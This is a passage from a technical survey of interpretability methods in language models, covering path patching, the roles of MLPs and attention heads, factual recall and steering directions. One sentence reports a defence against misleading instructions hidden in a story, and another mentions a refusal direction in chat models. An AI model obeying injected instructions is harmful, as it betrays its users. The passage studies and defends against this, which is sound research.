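| Nguyen and colleagues | Nothing | Every route, including those through other heads |

A study that searches only for heads will miss the MLPs under any of these rules. If it freezes the MLPs, the scores exclude routes through them, and if it recomputes them, their effects are included in the heads' scores. Nguyen and colleagues justify leaving MLPs out by citing earlier evidence that attention routes information while MLPs store facts. That division may be reasonable for their task, but a search with only heads as senders cannot test it.

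### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths. Wherever several later parts of a network read the same output, they give each reader its own copy of everything that produced it. Repeating this turns the network into a tree in which each copy of the input feeds exactly one path. The network with two blocks from earlier, with its four paths, becomes

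$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four inputs are the same prompt, the tree computes the same output as the original network. If only $x_3$ is replaced with the corrupted prompt, only the path through both blocks is corrupted.

The head and MLP above become a tree with two inputs, $h(x_1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(h(x_2)-1)$. Corrupting only $x_1$ is the frozen experiment and gives 2. Corrupting both inputs is the recomputed experiment and gives 0. The tree also lets us corrupt only $x_2$, which neither version of pass 3 does. This changes the MLP's input while keeping the head's own write clean, and it also gives 2.

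A hypothesis names the paths that matter. These paths get a reference prompt $x_r$, and all the others get a corrupted prompt $x_c$. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Write $G_H$ for the output of this mixed run and $\delta$ for a measure of difference. The average unexplained effect and the proportion explained are

$$\text{AUE} = E\big[\delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r,x_c))\big], \qquad \text{explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}},$$

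where ATE is the average effect of corrupting every path under study. The proportion can be negative if the mixed run differs more from the original than the fully corrupted run does. The logic is the reverse of the backward search, which corrupts one path and looks for damage. Here the researcher corrupts everything outside the explanation and hopes to find none.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for using the same corrupted prompt on all the unimportant paths. Suppose three blocks compute the same function and the model averages their outputs. If each block received a different corrupted prompt, the average would generally not match what any real prompt produces, as it does when they share one. Paths that cancel one another also still cancel when they share a prompt. Finally, the computer can calculate each repeated term once and reuse it, which avoids building a tree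 that grows exponentially with depth.

### The induction-head experiment

The main test was of a well-known explanation of induction heads, which complete repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because that token followed "N" earlier. In the simplest account, a previous-token head marks "athan" as preceded by "N". At the second "N", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

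Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. From its attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They tested the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts not used in training, and measured the loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. When they fed random other text into every path through the two induction heads, the loss changed by 0.702 per token on average, counting rises and falls alike. This change is the baseline that counts as 0% explained.

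The simple account can be divided into three hypotheses: the induction heads' values depend only on the token being copied, their queries only on the current token, and their keys only on what head 0.0 writes. Tested separately, these hypotheses explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect respectively, but all three combined explained only 28.2%.

| Hypothesis | Explained | Loss difference left |
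|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 28.2% | 0.504 |
| Plus first-layer heads reading the token at their own position | 48.6% | 0.361 |
| Plus a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% | 0.315 |
| Plus paths that let head 1.5 copy any repeated token | 73.5% | 0.186 |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Their output there is a second encoding of the same token, which the induction heads could also use. The first refinement allowed for this, raising the value hypothesis to 86.2% and the query hypothesis to 72.6%. The key hypothesis reached only 55.8%, which suggested that tokens before the previous one also mattered, so the second refinement let the heads match longer patterns.

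To find what their explanation still missed, the researchers looked at single tokens where the restricted model did worse than the original. These were often names that had already appeared, even when the word before them was different. Head 1.5 also seems to copy words that tend to recur. The three-token hypothesis explained 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but 46% on uncommon tokens that had merely appeared before.

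So the simple account identifies real heads and a real mechanism but leaves out most of their effect. In this model, everything it omits runs through first-layer attention or directly from the embeddings. A model with MLPs has many more routes that a short account could leave out. The measure is strict, though, because 100% requires the same loss on every token. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit comes from comparing averages, in which opposite errors can cancel, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

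### Studies that treat MLPs as senders and receivers

Path patching can also test MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using the year-completion task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They scored the model by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and it averaged 81.7%. In the corrupted prompts, the start year always ended in 01, which makes nearly any completion valid, including low numbers.

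Patching each component's direct path to the logits picked out MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Because MLPs cannot bring in the start year themselves, the researchers next patched the paths into these MLPs. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8 to 10. To find which components act through MLP 10, they patched two paths together, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and one that passes through MLP 11 first. MLP 9 depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

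The heads attend to the start year and copy it, so on their own they push the output towards "32", which is not a valid answer. MLPs 9 and 10 then push it towards later years. If Hanna and colleagues had searched only for heads and let the MLPs recompute, they would have credited the heads with a comparison that the MLPs perform. When only the paths in the circuit received the clean prompt, the score was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original score. Corrupting those paths and keeping the rest clean lowered it to −36.6%.

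*Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies path patching to a larger model, testing both heads and MLPs in LLaMA2-7B on single-word translation. In the corrupted prompts, "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. Fewer than 5% of heads changed the correct token's logit by more than 1%. MLPs after layer 15 changed it by more than 5%, and the last one by 70%, while the MLPs in layers 0 to 14 had almost no effect.

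The result for the early layers is easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues froze the other heads and used the logits as the receiver. An early MLP that supplies information to a later head would therefore score close to zero. To find such an MLP, a researcher has to make the later head's query, key or value the receiver. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a version of path patching that allows this, in which both heads and MLPs can be senders or receivers.

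Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, tested a much longer route in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. Each image shows a row of panels containing a shape and a letter each, and the model answers questions such as which letter is inside the star. In their account, "binding" heads find the right panel when the model processes the word "star". "Relay" heads carry a pointer to that panel to the token where the answer begins, and "gaze" heads follow the pointer and read the letter.

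The researchers ran the model on a second image with a different question and copied the binding heads' outputs into the first run. They paired the runs so that each kind of information the patch might copy would produce a different letter. If the patch copied a pointer to a location, the model should name the letter at that location in the first image.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch the 16 binding heads | Letter at the new location in 85.9% of cases |
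| Same patch, gaze heads' queries held at their original values | Original answer in 98.4% |
| Same patch, relay heads given their original values | Original answer in 99.8% |
| Otherwise unedited run, with only the relay heads reading from the patched one | Letter at the new location in 89.0% |

The second and third rows show that the pointer depends on this route, and the fourth shows that the route through the relay heads is enough. The evidence is unusually good because the model switches to the answer the researchers predicted, and few of the disruptions that could lower a score would also produce that particular letter.

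Even here, Gandikota and colleagues found a second route. When they stopped the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right answer 88.2% of the time, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the question and the answer. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of the answers intact. No single MLP at the shape word carried the pointer, although testing MLPs one at a time could miss a signal spread over several. The late MLPs do matter for the answer itself, because they combine the concept from the image with the language of the question to produce a word.

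### How the corrupted prompt decides the result

A path can score highly only if it carries something that differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how much this matters with prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with a larger number. They disturbed one head at a time, either by giving it its value from a prompt with a different number or by adding random noise to the number's embedding, and compared the two methods.

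The intact model gave an 88.1% probability that the next token was a number. Patching in noise lowered this to 82.5% through head 5.6 and 83.9% through head 6.1. Patching in a different number left it almost unchanged, at 88.0% and 88.3% respectively. The researchers suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the token is a number. Both prompts contain a number, so patching between them doesn't change that information, and the paths that carry it look unimportant.

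This can be an advantage if the aim is to study how the model uses the number's size. The paths through heads 8.8 and 9.1 alone explained 72.8% of the effect of changing the number, and those through eight of the 144 heads explained 98.0%. This explanation is compact, but it covers only the choice between numbers, and the paths include whatever later MLPs do with the heads' output.

Path patching also requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect being studied, which are hard to construct for many behaviours. *The Same But Different* (2024) therefore combines it with information flow routes, which compute how much each component contributes to the residual stream on a single prompt. This second method doesn't require pairs, but it tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

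### Mixed states and paths that interact

Freezing creates combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. In the example with the frozen MLP, the head writes 0 while the MLP still writes 2, a value it computes only when the head writes 2. This matters little when the receiver is the final stream, because the last step only adds up the contributions, apart from the normalisation. It matters more when the receiver is a nonlinear MLP or an attention head, which may respond abnormally to such combinations. Using prompts that differ in one detail keeps the combinations closer to normal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer such prompts to noise for this reason, though they acknowledge that they cannot say for certain which is more accurate without a known correct answer.

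Path scores also include interaction effects. Suppose two heads each write 1, a later MLP writes $2 \times \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1) = 2$, and the logit is again the sum, 4. Removing either head and letting the MLP recompute lowers the logit by 3, because the MLP then writes 0. The two scores add up to 6, although the logit is only 4. If one head is already gone, removing the other lowers the logit by only 1. A head's route through the MLP therefore contributes 2 when the other head is present and 0 when it is absent. Researchers can measure the route in both a clean and a corrupted run, or patch related paths together, as Hanna and colleagues did for MLP 10.

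Redundancy also affects tests of whole hypotheses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that contains a majority explains the output completely, even though the remaining components do the same thing. A high proportion explained therefore shows that the named paths are sufficient on the tested prompts, but other paths may be just as important. The greater-than circuit has somewhat better support, because Hanna and colleagues also ran the reverse test and the model failed.

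*The Key Handoff* (2026) studies language models that mix attention with other kinds of layers. It divides an intervention's effect at one layer into the part that passes through that layer's heads and the part that bypasses them. As a check, applying both parts together reproduces the full intervention with zero error, so the division leaves out no route. In Nemotron-H, passing on the changes in all 32 heads had an effect of 1.48 logits, while passing on the changes in the 24 heads outside the selected group alone had an effect of 0.22.

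### The cost of the search

One step of the backward search can take two runs per sender for each pair of prompts. With 200 pairs, that is up to 57,600 runs for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and about 460,000 for a model with 1,152 heads. Each new receiver requires another round, and including MLPs adds both senders and receivers.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by discarding unpromising heads before the search. Its pruning score multiplies the size of a head's weights by how much its input activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. Combined with a standard pruning method, the score removed 56% of heads on average and cut computation by 60 to 93%, and the search still found circuits similar to those from the full search. On a task about gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, the score kept every head in the path-patching circuit, but it kept 38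 heads in total, so pruning alone was not enough to isolate the circuit. The method leaves out MLPs, so it doesn't yet reduce the computation for searches that include them, where the reduction would help most.

Isolating complete paths is harder still. In the four-pass method, a change to the receiver spreads through everything after it, so the score covers many paths that share one connection. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead pass on only the change along a single path. If $\Delta_a$ is the change in what component $a$ writes, the next component $b$ on the path passes on

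$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$

and so on up to the logits, while every other route keeps its clean value. This has the same effect as corrupting one input of the tree, and it works for MLPs as well as heads. In the example with one head and one MLP, $\Delta_a = -2$ gives $\Delta_b = 0 - 2 = -2$, which is exactly the share that goes through the MLP.

Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This can miss paths whose effects cancel each other further back. On the indirect object task, they recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. On a benchmark that scores how well circuits preserve the behaviour, the method reached 2.24 for GPT-2 small, among the best results, but only 0.35 for Qwen-2.5, where a random circuit scored 0.28. They suspect their search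 covered too few of the larger model's paths.

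## Case studies of early MLPs that supply what later heads read

To find early MLPs that act through later heads, researchers have mostly chosen a particular head and examined what it reads. The simplest known path runs through one MLP and one head.

### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that read a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", and raise the logit of the next one, "Tuesday". The paper reports these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

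Suppose such a head attends only to the token $t$, written as a vector with a single 1. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream at that position contains the embedding $W_E t$, the output of the first MLP, and whatever later layers have added. Let $W_{OV}$ be the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix, which together determine what it copies. Once the attention is fixed, the head is linear and acts on each part of the stream separately:

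$$W_{OV}\big(W_E t + \text{MLP}_0(W_E t) + \dots\big) = W_{OV}W_E t + W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E t) + \dots$$

Elhage and colleagues read a head's function from the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which includes only the first term. Gould and colleagues use the second term instead:

$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E t).$$

For "Monday", the calculation has four steps:

1. $W_E$ gives the embedding of "Monday".
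2. The first MLP turns it into a vector that encodes roughly "first in its sequence" plus "day of the week".
3. $W_{OV}$ maps this vector to the head's output.
4. $W_U$ converts the output to logits, and "Tuesday" gets the highest logit of the seven days.

A head counts as a successor head if the correct token ranks first in this way for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including the numbers up to 200, the months and the letters.

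Gould and colleagues then studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0. They split the first MLP's outputs into directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share the direction that mattered most to the head. Given only the direction for one digit, the head favoured numbers ending in the next digit. A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numbers also gave the right position for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as months and number words. The first MLP therefore supplies the position in the sequence and a head 12 layers later advances it by one, so an explanation based on the head alone would wrongly attribute both steps to the head.

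These directions also allow some control. Subtracting the direction for 5 from the MLP's output for "fifth" and adding the direction for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed. Changing "35" to end in 3 produced "43", because the head favours larger numbers and the directions don't capture that preference. The directions could not steer days or letters at all. The head must therefore also read something else from the stream.

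Most of this evidence comes from multiplying weights along one short path, which leaves out anything that layers 1 to 11 add. The head also does more than succession, which accounted for 38.2% of its reduction in loss on ordinary text. Some of the rest came from completing acronyms.

### Factual recall with the later MLPs cut off

Researchers have studied factual recall for longer, and it involves many MLPs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), then restored clean activations one place at a time. This is denoising, so the score for each restoration is a pure indirect effect.

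Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than MLPs, so a search that began at the output would have found late attention first.

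A restored state could affect the answer through later MLPs or by routes that bypass them. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped much, but restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. They saw no similar change when they did the same with attention instead of the MLPs.

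The early state identifies the subject, but the middle MLPs have to process it before the model can produce "Seattle". Above those layers, the residual stream already contains their output. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

The severed run mixes restored and corrupted activations, which complicates the comparison. The frozen MLPs still write outputs computed from a noisy name, and more of these outputs follow the restored layer when that layer is lower. Some of the lost effect could come from this misleading information rather than from the missing computation.

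### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the MLPs write and how later layers use it. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") before it reads the subject.

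To see what the subject's last token contains by then, the researchers projected its state onto the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. They counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of top tokens found in the paragraphs rose through the layers to nearly 50%, while the average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

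Geva and colleagues then set either the MLP or the attention updates at this token to zero for ten layers in a row. Removing the early MLP updates cut the share of related words by about 88% on average, while removing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. They call the MLPs' contribution subject enrichment.

Attention layers extract the answer more often than MLPs do. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When this happened, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads were selecting one property from many.

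The two stages depend on each other. When the researchers gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's state, extraction fell by up to 50%. This drop is better evidence for the route than the count of related words, because the count relies on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers.

The heads also store some of the facts. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Heads therefore do more than copy facts stored in MLPs, though an account based only on late heads would miss the enrichment.

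### Why locating a fact did not predict where to edit it

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing facts. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the second weight matrix of one MLP so that the subject's usual activation there produces a new answer. They used the average tracing results to choose the layer. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is largest.

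In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the usual methods edit, but edits at layer 6 still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

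This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variance, about 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

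They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers have accumulated. This fits the account of enrichment and extraction. The upper heads read a sum, so any earlier MLP can change the answer if it writes strongly enough at the subject's last token.

The edits at layer 25 of 28 are harder to explain this way. Only three layers of attention remain to carry the new answer to the last position, so the edit may rely on a path that is normally inactive. A successful edit shows that a write at that layer can control the answer, but the model may have computed the original answer elsewhere. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they don't treat the tracing results as wrong.

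### Early attention and higher layers

Later work on other models found a less uniform pattern. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the restoration and severing experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar early-MLP pattern. But in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention at the subject's last token also had a large effect.

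Severing layers gave a different result. For each model, the researchers severed the attention layers and then the MLP layers where the restoration effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much the restoration effect dropped for the four models they discuss most.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
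| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. They then set attention updates at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table, removing early attention sharply reduced the share of the top 50 predictions related to the subject. They conclude that these models store many facts in early attention.

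Another explanation fits all three experiments. A name often spans several tokens, and only attention can move information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Restoring early attention would then help because it supplies the full name, and removing it would hurt for the same reason. Severing it would have little effect because the restored state already contains the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same pattern in GPT-J, where early attention has a strong effect that mostly remains after severing, and suggests that the model is recognising the subject's name there. The MLPs would still store the facts under this explanation, but it doesn't explain why Qwen differs from GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues leave the cause open.

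There is also evidence that higher layers hold facts. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied how Llama 2 7B completes 889 prompts, such as "Mozart's mother is", which it completes with "Maria". They first scored individual neurons by how much each raised the log probability of the answer, counting each dimension of an attention head's output as a neuron. They then took the 300 highest-scoring attention neurons and calculated how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. This step finds MLP neurons that influence the answer only through attention, which a ranking by direct effect would miss.

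At the subject's position, MLP neurons in lower layers activated later attention neurons, as Geva and colleagues had found. The same sequence then recurred in higher layers, at the relation ("mother") and the last token. Yu and colleagues place knowledge about the subject in layers 7 to 20, and knowledge that combines the subject with the relation in layers 20 to 31.

The model's state at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. That state can encode both "Maria" and "Leopold", but the model needs a later step to select one. Yu and colleagues found that the logit difference between the two names began to grow only at the relation and last positions.

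The division between layers could also explain some errors. The researchers gave the model 568 two-step questions, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which the subject, the intermediate answer and the final answer were all people. The model answered 52.3% correctly and gave the intermediate answer ("Maria") in 42.4%. When it stopped early, attention fetched information about Maria at around layer 28, leaving few layers to look up her spouse.

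This account depends largely on products of weights and activations, which show that one neuron could drive another but not what would happen without the first. The researchers also tested the account's practical use by adding a connection that lets lower layers read higher-layer states from other positions. The connection improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, though the extra computation might help for other reasons.

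### Moving a request from one prompt to another

Factual recall needs information from the weights, but in a retrieval task the prompt contains the answer, so it seems more likely that heads could solve it without MLPs. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters on retrieval tasks, such as answering a question about a short story.

Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, one layer at a time, a method they call request-patching. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in its story, and the second tells a different story and asks for the main character's name. After a patch at a middle layer, the model names the city in the second story, combining the first prompt's request with the second prompt's text. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the expected answer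 kept at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers.

One vector at one position is therefore enough to control which question the model answers. To protect Pythia-12B from misleading instructions hidden in a story, the researchers patched in the request from a single trusted prompt, which raised the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%.

A natural explanation is that the request enters the queries of later heads, which then attend to the right word and copy it. Variengien and Winsor tested this on Pythia-2.8B with prompts that asked for the season in a story. They tried to make the model give the character's name instead, either by request-patching or by changing only the heads' attention. For the second method, they forced every head's attention over the story to match a reference run that paired the same story with the question about the name. They then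 used path patching to measure direct effects on the logits.

| Intervention | Probability of the name | Heads' direct effect, compared with reference | MLPs' direct effect, compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-patching | 0.69 | −11.4% | +4.8% |
| Attention patterns only | 0.14 | +9.2% | −26.0% |

With only the attention patterns changed, the heads attended to the right word and contributed slightly more than in the reference run, but the model gave the name a probability of only 0.14. An explanation based only on the heads would have predicted a high probability. The main difference from the reference run was in the MLPs.

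Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLPs could still read the question about the season and suppressed an answer that didn't match it. Request-patching replaces the question in the stream, which removes the mismatch. But a smaller contribution from the MLPs need not mean suppression, since they may simply have failed to support the name. The model was also not just returning to its original question, because the season received a probability of only 0.06 and about 80% went to other tokens. The researchers say further experiments would be needed to settle this.

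The same case study shows that a head that matters on one prompt may matter little on another. Variengien and Winsor listed the components that supplied more than 3% of the effect on each prompt. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of these components, compared with 83% when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same prompt. Head 22.9 wrote the city to the output when the city was "Cusco" but contributed little for other cities. Someone who studied only one prompt about Cusco could easily have concluded that this head finds cities in general.

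### A task where heads do most of the work

The image task in Qwen3-VL-8B described earlier is nearly the opposite case, because binding heads find the panel that contains the requested shape. Gandikota and colleagues tested how the heads do this by patching the heads' queries and keys separately, using a second run with a different image and question.

| Patched from the second run | What the model then answers | Share of cases |
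|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Letter inside the other run's requested shape, found in its own image | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | Letter at the place where its own requested shape sits in the other image | 83.1% |
| Both | Letter at the place where the other run's shape sits in the other image | 95.0% |

In every row, the letter comes from the model's own image. The queries carry the request, and the keys carry the panel layout. The task requires matching the two, which attention does with a dot product. The model doesn't need to look up any facts. In the greater-than task described earlier, by contrast, heads could copy the start year, but MLPs had to work out which years came later.

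The model also depends on the relay heads, which pass the pointer on. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped 16 of them from reading the text at the token where the answer begins, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases. When they blocked 16 random heads in the same layers instead, it kept its answer in 99.8% of cases. They found the same kinds of heads in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

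The comparison with factual recall is slightly uneven because Gandikota and colleagues found no single MLP that carries the pointer, whereas Geva and colleagues removed ten layers of MLPs at once. The binding heads are also in layers 15 to 21, so their queries read a residual stream that many MLPs have already written to. Those MLPs may help form the representation of "star" that the queries use, even if none of them locates the panel.

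## Adding, removing or swapping a single direction

The case studies followed a signal from the component that writes it to the component that reads it. A researcher can also skip the tracing and change the signal in the residual stream directly. Let $z$ be the stream at one position, $z'$ the stream on another prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. There are three basic interventions:

| Intervention | New value of the stream |
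|---|---|
| Steering | $z + \alpha v$ |
| Directional ablation | $z - (v\cdot z)\,v$ |
| Swapping | $z + (v\cdot z' - v\cdot z)\,v$ |

Steering adds a chosen multiple of $v$ to the residual stream, regardless of the stream's existing projection onto $v$. Directional ablation sets that projection to zero. Swapping replaces the projection with its value on another prompt and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, so it is activation patching restricted to one direction.

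Researchers often find $v$ by averaging the activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Another method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to train $v$ so that swapping along it changes the output in a chosen way.

### The case for single directions

A direction is a compact explanation. Researchers can often estimate one from a few prompts and use it to change the model's behaviour on new ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) starts from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction can represent refusal in chat models.

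Unlike path-by-path methods, ablation can cut every path that carries a signal along $v$ without requiring a researcher to list the paths. If $v$ is removed from the embedding and from everything that each component writes, the stream contains no $v$ at any layer, so no head or MLP can read a signal along it. Later components can't restore the signal along $v$ either, although they can still carry the same information in another direction.

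Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide unusually good evidence that a compact edit can change a variable the model uses. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model wrote this bit, they shifted the stream towards its average for the opposite value without changing the text. If the stream holds the state, the model should apply the next move to the altered bit.

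In two versions of the task with different update rules, the next state followed the altered bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit did not just push the model towards one answer. In a 3,584-dimensional space, editing one direction was enough for the full effect in one version, and editing two was enough in the other.

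In the version that needed one direction, blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect that editing the bit had on the answer. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect. A model can therefore store a variable in very few dimensions and still use many components to read it.

Most steering experiments have no known update rule to check their results against. Steering also does not always work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how later studies dampened early optimism about it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests several possible reasons, such as the direction overlapping with unrelated features or the strength needed varying too much between prompts.

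### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even when steering works every time, it doesn't show what in the model produces the direction, what uses it, or what else would have had the same effect.

Controlling a direction can work no matter how many components wrote to it. The resulting change in the output also combines the responses of every later component that reads that direction.

Many vectors other than $\alpha v$ could have the same effect. Suppose the only later component that matters responds to $r\cdot z$, where $r$ is a fixed vector. Adding $\alpha v$ changes this by $\alpha\, r\cdot v$, and so does adding any vector $u$ with $r\cdot u = \alpha\, r\cdot v$. In a stream with 3,584 dimensions, these vectors form a 3,583-dimensional set, and some of them are perpendicular to $v$. Successful steering therefore shows that $v$ overlaps with something the model can respond to, but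 not that the model normally uses $v$.

### A direction for choosing a tool

Language model agents have to choose among tools, such as one that fetches the weather and one that schedules a meeting. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a direction controls this choice. For each tool, they averaged the stream at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction for steering the model from the first tool to the second.

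A list of 15 tools gives 210 pairs of a starting tool and a different target tool. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model name the target for 56 to 78% of these pairs. Random vectors of the same length did so for at most three pairs.

This could happen even if the direction plays no part in the choice of tool, because adding a vector at the last layer can raise the score of the target's name. The failures are consistent with that explanation. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", and steering never switched a request between them, since it could only affect the first token, which these names share.

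Wu and colleagues therefore compared the steering direction with an output direction, built from the unembedding weights to raise the target name's score, at each layer of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering direction switched more requests in the middle layers, but the output direction switched at least as many near the last layer. They then removed everything aligned with any tool's output direction from the steering direction and rescaled it to its original length. At the best middle layer of each model, 92 to 100% of the switches remained, while at the last layer at most two of the 210 pairs still switched.

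So the direction does something in the middle layers that raising a name's score does not. It works better than the output direction there, but at the strength used in the main tests, steering still switched more requests at the last layer than in the middle layers.

The researchers also measured how much of the natural difference between two requests lies along the steering direction. They patched the stream's full difference from one request into the other, then patched only the part along the direction. Across five models, the full patch closed at least a fifth of the logit gap between the two tools at 29 layers. At those layers, the part along the direction had 30 to 84% of the full patch's effect. As with the true-or-false neurons described earlier, the direction carries a large share of the signal but not all of it.

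It is less clear which components write the direction. When the researchers swapped single components between requests, two attention heads in the middle of Gemma 3 4B had the largest effects. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest MLP layers had about as much effect as the strongest heads. These components do not form a complete circuit.

The study also shows why reading a direction is weak evidence on its own. The tool averages can predict which tool a new request needs, but a separate text encoder that sees only the request does about as well. A high projection may therefore reflect what the request is about rather than a choice the model has made.

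### How a steering vector travels

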